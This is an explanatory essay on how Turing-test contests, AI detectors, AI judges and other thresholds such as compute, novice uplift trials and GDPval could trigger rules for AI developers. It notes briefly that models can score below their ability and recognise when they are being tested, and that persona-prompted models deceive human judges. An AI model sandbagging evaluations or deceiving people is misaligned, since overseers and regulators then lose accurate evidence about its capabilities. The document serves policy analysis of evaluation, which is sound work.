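Detectors also do well on ordinary prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them on a large collection of human and AI writing. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors and mostly kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words and on text altered to avoid detection. The other detectors were less consistent.

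Jabarian and Imas recommend setting the highest acceptable error rate before comparing detectors. For example, an organiser might accept only a detector that mislabels at most one human text in 200 as AI. Pangram was the only detector that could meet this limit and still catch AI text reliably.

A fixed detector is easier to game than a changing group of people, because an entrant with access to it can rewrite a program's replies until they pass. Organisers could keep their choice of detector secret until the contest, or use several.

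### AI judges that ask the questions

Agarwal reports that seven chatbots caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. The report is based on *When machines judge humanness*, a study by researchers at Paris Cité University. Each chatbot could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions before deciding whether it was a person or an AI.

Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, gives the figure as three out of 238, but 238 is the total number of tests, including those with human partners. Twenty people took part, so if each of the seven models questioned all of them, 140 tests were with people and 98 with AI.

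Even three out of 98 is far worse than guessing, which would have caught about half. The judges called almost everyone human. A judge that always answers "human" gets every person right and every machine wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of people in the test. Making the models choose between two partners would have removed this bias, but they probably still would have done badly, because on average they gave AI partners an 88 per cent chance of being human and real people only 78 per cent.

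The judges caught three AI partners, all of which had received minimal instructions to act human. They caught none of those with detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, vary their replies and make small mistakes. Three cases are too few to show that the detailed instructions helped.

Language models acting as judges asked most often about emotions, memories and behaviour, and usually based their verdicts on whether the personality and feelings seemed authentic. Human judges rely on similar impressions, so replacing them with language models may preserve the mistakes that entrants already know how to exploit.

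People also did better than AI judges in the experiment by Di Maio and colleagues, which put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone to name the humans. Participants did not know how many people were in their room, so they could not work out the answer by elimination.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent accuracy on recorded spoken dialogues, compared with 73 per cent for people. Several of the AI judges labelled most dialogues human, while one was strongly biased towards labelling them machine. An organiser could therefore change the result by choosing a different AI judge.

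### A test in which models imitate each other

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, propose a test without humans. Model B talks to a hidden partner, which is either another copy of B or a different model, A, pretending to be B. Model A passes if B's accuracy in telling the two apart is no higher than 50 per cent plus a small margin, which serves a similar purpose to the margin in an equivalence test.

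Researchers tested nine language models in an imitation game spanning 2,160 conversations, scoring each model on how often it deceived the others and how often it judged correctly. The resulting ranking differed from one based on standard benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis in only two places, where neighbouring models had swapped positions. This is some evidence that an imitation game can measure general ability when the judges are capable and no human stereotypes are involved.

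Models that were good at deceiving were not always good at judging. GPT-5.4 deceived the other models most often, 91 per cent of the time, but only 55 per cent of its own verdicts were right.

The experiment also suggests that a longer test helps only if the judges know how to use the extra time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's accuracy was 40 per cent after one exchange and 90 per cent after three or more. Ministral 8B, a much weaker model, was no more accurate with extra exchanges when it judged Gemini. The experiment tested only five pairs of models this way.

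Mitropolsky and colleagues describe how a developer could cheat by storing a secret password in every copy of its model. The model could then expose any imitator by asking for the password. They propose letting the imitator question a copy of the target first, so that it can ask for the password too. Human tests have a milder form of this problem when judges and confederates share knowledge that the program lacks, such as where students on their campus eat lunch.

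Each comparison between two models used only 50 to 80 conversations, so the measured accuracy could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers set the margin to zero, the results were often inconsistent. Model A could pass against B, and B against C, while A failed against C. Because the models imitate each other, the test does not measure whether people would mistake any of them for a person.

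## Whether a contest-style test can trigger rules for AI developers

A developer that wants its model to fail a Turing test has a much easier job than a contest entrant trying to make a program seem human, because the model only has to be recognizable as a machine. It can say that it is an AI, write in polished paragraphs, or decline to answer questions about its childhood. Commercial chatbots do most of this anyway, so a developer could get a low score without appearing to cheat.

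If a high score led to an audit or a ban instead of a prize, the regulator would want the model to use a persona, slang and typos, while the developer would want suspicious judges and lively human confederates.

### Whoever writes the prompt decides

Suppose a rule applies to any model that wins more than half of its games against real people. Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with a persona prompt but only 36 per cent without one. The rule would apply to GPT-4.5 if a regulator wrote the prompt and included a persona, but not if the developer wrote it and left the persona out.

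Moving the line creates other problems:

| Line | GPT-4.5 with persona (73%) | GPT-4.5 without persona (36%) | ELIZA (23%) | GPT-4o without persona (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 30% | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 22% | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

A rule that applied to systems scoring 22 per cent or more would cover ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and exempt GPT-4o. The two-point gap between them could easily be chance, but on these scores, any threshold low enough to cover GPT-4o would also cover ELIZA.

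A developer also benefits from a small test if the rule applies only when a model's win rate is significantly above 50 per cent. A model with a true win rate of 60 per cent would trigger the rule in only about 29 per cent of 30-game tests, but in about 97 per cent of 300-game tests. A regulator could reverse this incentive by applying the rule unless the developer proves that its model's win rate is below 50 per cent. The developer would then want more games, but it could still leave out the persona. A 1,000-game test without the persona would give a precise estimate of 36 per cent, but it would not measure how the model performs with a better prompt.

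High and low scores should therefore be treated differently. A high score in a sound test shows that a model can do the task under at least one set of instructions, while a low score may only mean that nobody tried the right ones. Models can also score below their ability, and some recognise when they are being tested. A sensible rule would count the highest score that any competent, independent team obtained, and would require the team to publish its method so others could check it for flaws.

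Tests without human judges have the same problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract puzzle environments in which a player must work out the rules by experimenting. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that let it carry its earlier reasoning forward and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. If a burdensome rule applied above 80 per cent, the company would have good reason to prefer the lower score.

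Publicity currently gives developers a reason to report high scores. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's launch the start of an "AGI era". If a regulator relied on such announcements and the scores had legal consequences, developers would probably boast less.

### Does imitation measure what the rules are about?

Even an honest win rate might be the wrong thing to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and this is hard to show for many AI tests. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only about 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. Many also lacked clear definitions of the broad qualities they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness.

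People have disagreed for an especially long time about what passing a Turing test shows. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three positions on language models, which are that they have passed and are therefore intelligent, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed. A legislature can't wait for philosophers to settle this, but it can ask the simpler question of whether a high win rate predicts the dangers a rule is meant to address, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

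There is little reason to think a contest-style test can trigger rules for AI developers. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports that judges based 35 per cent of their decisions mainly on linguistic style and 27 per cent on social and emotional traits. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) likewise concludes that these factors mattered more than traditional ideas of intelligence. A model could therefore be excellent at finding security flaws and still fail the test because it never makes a spelling mistake.

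José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues made a broader criticism in Science in August 2026. Their article, "The next Turing tests", argues that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI and superintelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by a Cambridge research centre, lists the three standpoints they would use instead:

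- **Diversity** is about whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, since AI progress isn't a single ladder towards human level.
- **Partnership** is about whether working with AI makes people more capable over time, or leaves them dependent and less skilled.
- **Systemicity** is about whether a use of AI benefits society overall, including people who never use it.

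The first of these is useful for writing rules. If abilities don't rise together, a single threshold for "human-level AI" will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, so each danger needs its own test. The other two are harder to turn into a trigger and seem better suited to reviewing a policy. A developer needs to know before release whether a duty applies, but a loss of skills might take years to appear and would depend on how schools and employers used the system.

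Defenders of the Turing test reasonably reply that passing for human is itself a hazard. In their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen accept that the test has known limitations as a measure of intelligence but defend it as a measure of deception. Their 2024 paper warns that deception by current systems may go undetected. A fraudster would also use a persona prompt, so the 73 per cent score with one is more relevant to this danger than the 36 per cent score without one.

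A test of fraud risk would still need a different design. Its participants shouldn't be looking for a machine, and it should measure what they do, such as whether they hand over a made-up password. The threshold would also be poor at distinguishing between developers. Judges could not reliably identify GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or LLaMa as machines when these models had a persona, and anyone can download LLaMa. When most leading models can meet a threshold, it makes more sense to place a duty on all of them, as disclosure laws do for chatbots that people might mistake for humans.

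### Training compute

Rules for AI developers already use another kind of threshold, and researchers have tested two more that could support one. Each measures something different and has its own weaknesses:

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could stay below a line | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-test win rate | Seeming human in a short chat | Leave out the persona | Dangerous abilities that don't affect conversation |
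| Training compute | The amount of calculation used to build a model | Stop just short of the line, or use more computing power after training | Small, efficient models |
| Trials with novices | Whether AI help lets people do something they otherwise couldn't | Use a restricted model, few people or little time | Help to experts, and dangers that nobody has tried to test |
| Blind expert grading | Whether experts prefer a model's work to a professional's | Use a weak setup, or publish no score | Physical work and poorly defined projects |

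The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

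A common estimate is that training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training used roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The model's training compute is the same under any prompt, including the persona prompt that raised its win rate.

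A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity. These are large advantages over a panel of judges.

Compute thresholds are weak because they measure effort instead of ability. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. A developer could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which may keep the small model below the threshold, depending on how the regulator counts the large model's computation.

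Some capability gains come after training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety report for a model released in July 2026, shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. A user who chooses a higher setting gets a more capable system without any more training compute.

The EU law partly allows for this. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users. The threshold determines which developers have to answer questions first, and both sides can then present better evidence.

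### Trials with novices

Researchers can test more directly whether a model is dangerous by checking whether it helps people do something dangerous. In a typical trial, they randomly divide novices into two groups. Both may use the internet, but only one may use an AI model. Both groups attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task, and the researchers compare how many in each succeed.

The answer can depend heavily on what counts as success. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave plans written without AI an average score of 25 per cent and those written with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63 per cent. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections.

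The research group Active Site then ran a larger trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Its 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

The comparison suggests that a better plan on paper doesn't necessarily mean greater practical ability, though the two trials used different tasks and models. A threshold based on graded plans might therefore trigger rules too early. But the laboratory trial had too few successes to show that AI help made no difference. Its result is compatible with AI help nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by more than three-quarters. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

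A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could take advantage of this uncertainty. It could recruit fewer people, give them less time or choose a task so hard that almost nobody finishes. It could also test the public version of a model, with safeguards that block some answers, even though the danger is that somebody will remove those safeguards. A regulator could reduce these problems by setting in advance the sample size and the smallest increase that would cause concern, and by requiring tests of a version without safeguards.

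Time is a harder problem, because participants need weeks or months for realistic laboratory work, and a newer model may have replaced the one they used by the time they finish. Trials like this are worth running on a few models that already look worrying, but a regulator could hardly require one before every release.

### Blind grading of professional work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", and the company has built a test of such work, *GDPval* (2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and some take several weeks.

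To grade a model's work, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled results, such as spreadsheets or presentations, one from the model and one from a human professional. The expert ranks them, giving the model a win, a tie or a loss, as Epoch AI explains. This resembles a three-party Turing test, except that the expert picks the better work rather than the work they think is human. Inventing personal details, such as a childhood, therefore does not help the model, and seeming like a machine hurts it only if the grader dislikes AI and recognises the style.

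The scores are high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these rates of wins or ties against professionals:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These figures count a tie as a success, as the 2014 organisers did with Eugene Goostman's "unsure" verdicts. A tie means more here, because matching a professional is an achievement. But the charter requires a system to outperform people, which the share of wins alone would measure better. The public leaderboard shows both figures, so a rule would have to specify which to use.

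OpenAI has since reported results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses AI graders and ranks models against each other on a chess-style scale. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). On the usual scale, that gap means a grader would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 81 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead, with 1,760. These scores show rapid progress, but they don't measure how often any of these models beats a human professional.

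EconoTimes noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score. The company may have had an ordinary reason, such as the benchmark becoming too easy. Still, a regulator could not base a rule on a score that developers are free to leave out.

The mix of tasks also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 per cent of plain-text tasks and 48 per cent of PowerPoint tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The test's designers could have changed the model's overall score substantially by choosing more of one kind. Prompting made a smaller difference than in the Turing tests. OpenAI's researchers raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points with better instructions and tools, partly by removing formatting faults.

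GDPval is therefore much better evidence about useful work than a Turing test, and probably harder to game. But it covers only well-specified tasks that people do on a computer. A score of 84.9 per cent doesn't show that a model could keep a job that involves unclear instructions, clients who change their minds and visits to building sites. It is also weak evidence about danger, because a model that writes excellent sales reports may be no help to someone making a weapon.

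### What the 2026 audits will check

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to bring in outside auditors. They agreed to the first deadlines in December 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord doesn't specify when the auditors must finish.

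| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors will mainly check the companies' own controls. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models don't hack into other systems. The outside auditor then assesses whether these controls work, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

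A White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job more loosely as helping "to monitor model safety". None of the published commitments sets a score at which a model counts as too dangerous to release. The auditors may also start with little to audit against, because the companies don't need minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors.

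The accord is voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and President Trump called the agreement only morally binding. Publication could partly make up for this by letting outsiders compare the auditors' methods. Secrecy has already caused complaints about a related scheme, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September 2026, a group of organisations asked the White House to publish that framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

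Even an audit limited to controls could help with opposed incentives. OpenAI concluded in July that GPT-5.6 did not cross its "Critical" threshold for biology or cybersecurity. It had tested the model's cyber abilities with reduced safeguards, as a capability test should. But OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the results and would have faced the consequences of a higher rating. An auditor with access to the records could see which prompts the company tried, whether it left out any results and whether it released the same model it tested, none of which a panel of judges could learn from a conversation.

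### Opening an investigation

A human-judged test is more useful if a high score leads to an investigation instead of deciding what happens to a model. Drug regulators treat doctors' reports of side effects in much the same way. A cluster of reports can be a good reason to investigate a drug, even though it doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

A test can be too unreliable to justify banning a model but still be good enough to justify investigating it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models need stricter safeguards, and that a test flags nine of these and 27 of the other 90. Three-quarters of the flagged models would be false alarms. If the regulator banned every flagged model, it would ban 27 without good reason. If it investigated them instead, the developers of those 27 would lose some time and money, but the regulator would still look closely at nine of the ten models that need stricter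 safeguards.

Human judges can also invent new questions and follow up on strange answers, which fixed tests cannot do. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that a high benchmark score may partly reflect memorised training data. Somebody who talks to a model for an afternoon may notice a danger that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark.

The EU AI Act already contains a procedure of this kind. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk at European level. The Commission can then demand documents, obtain access to the model and have its own experts evaluate it. The panel's suspicion is enough to start this process, but the Commission must reach its own conclusion. The exact threshold therefore matters much less than it did in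 the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, where payments depended directly on a panel's verdict.

A low score must not exempt a model from investigation, because developers would then have the same reason to hold their models back as they would under a fixed threshold. In the example, a developer could easily turn one of the nine correct flags into a miss by leaving out the right prompt. The regulator therefore needs other ways to open a case, such as high training compute, a serious incident or a report from an employee.

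A competitor could also abuse the procedure by using a carefully chosen prompt and a gullible panel to get a rival investigated. The regulator should therefore ask for the transcripts and have an independent team repeat the test before demanding anything expensive. A regulator with too many cases might ignore the alerts. Requiring it to publish a reply by a deadline would help, even if the reply only explained why it had decided not to investigate.
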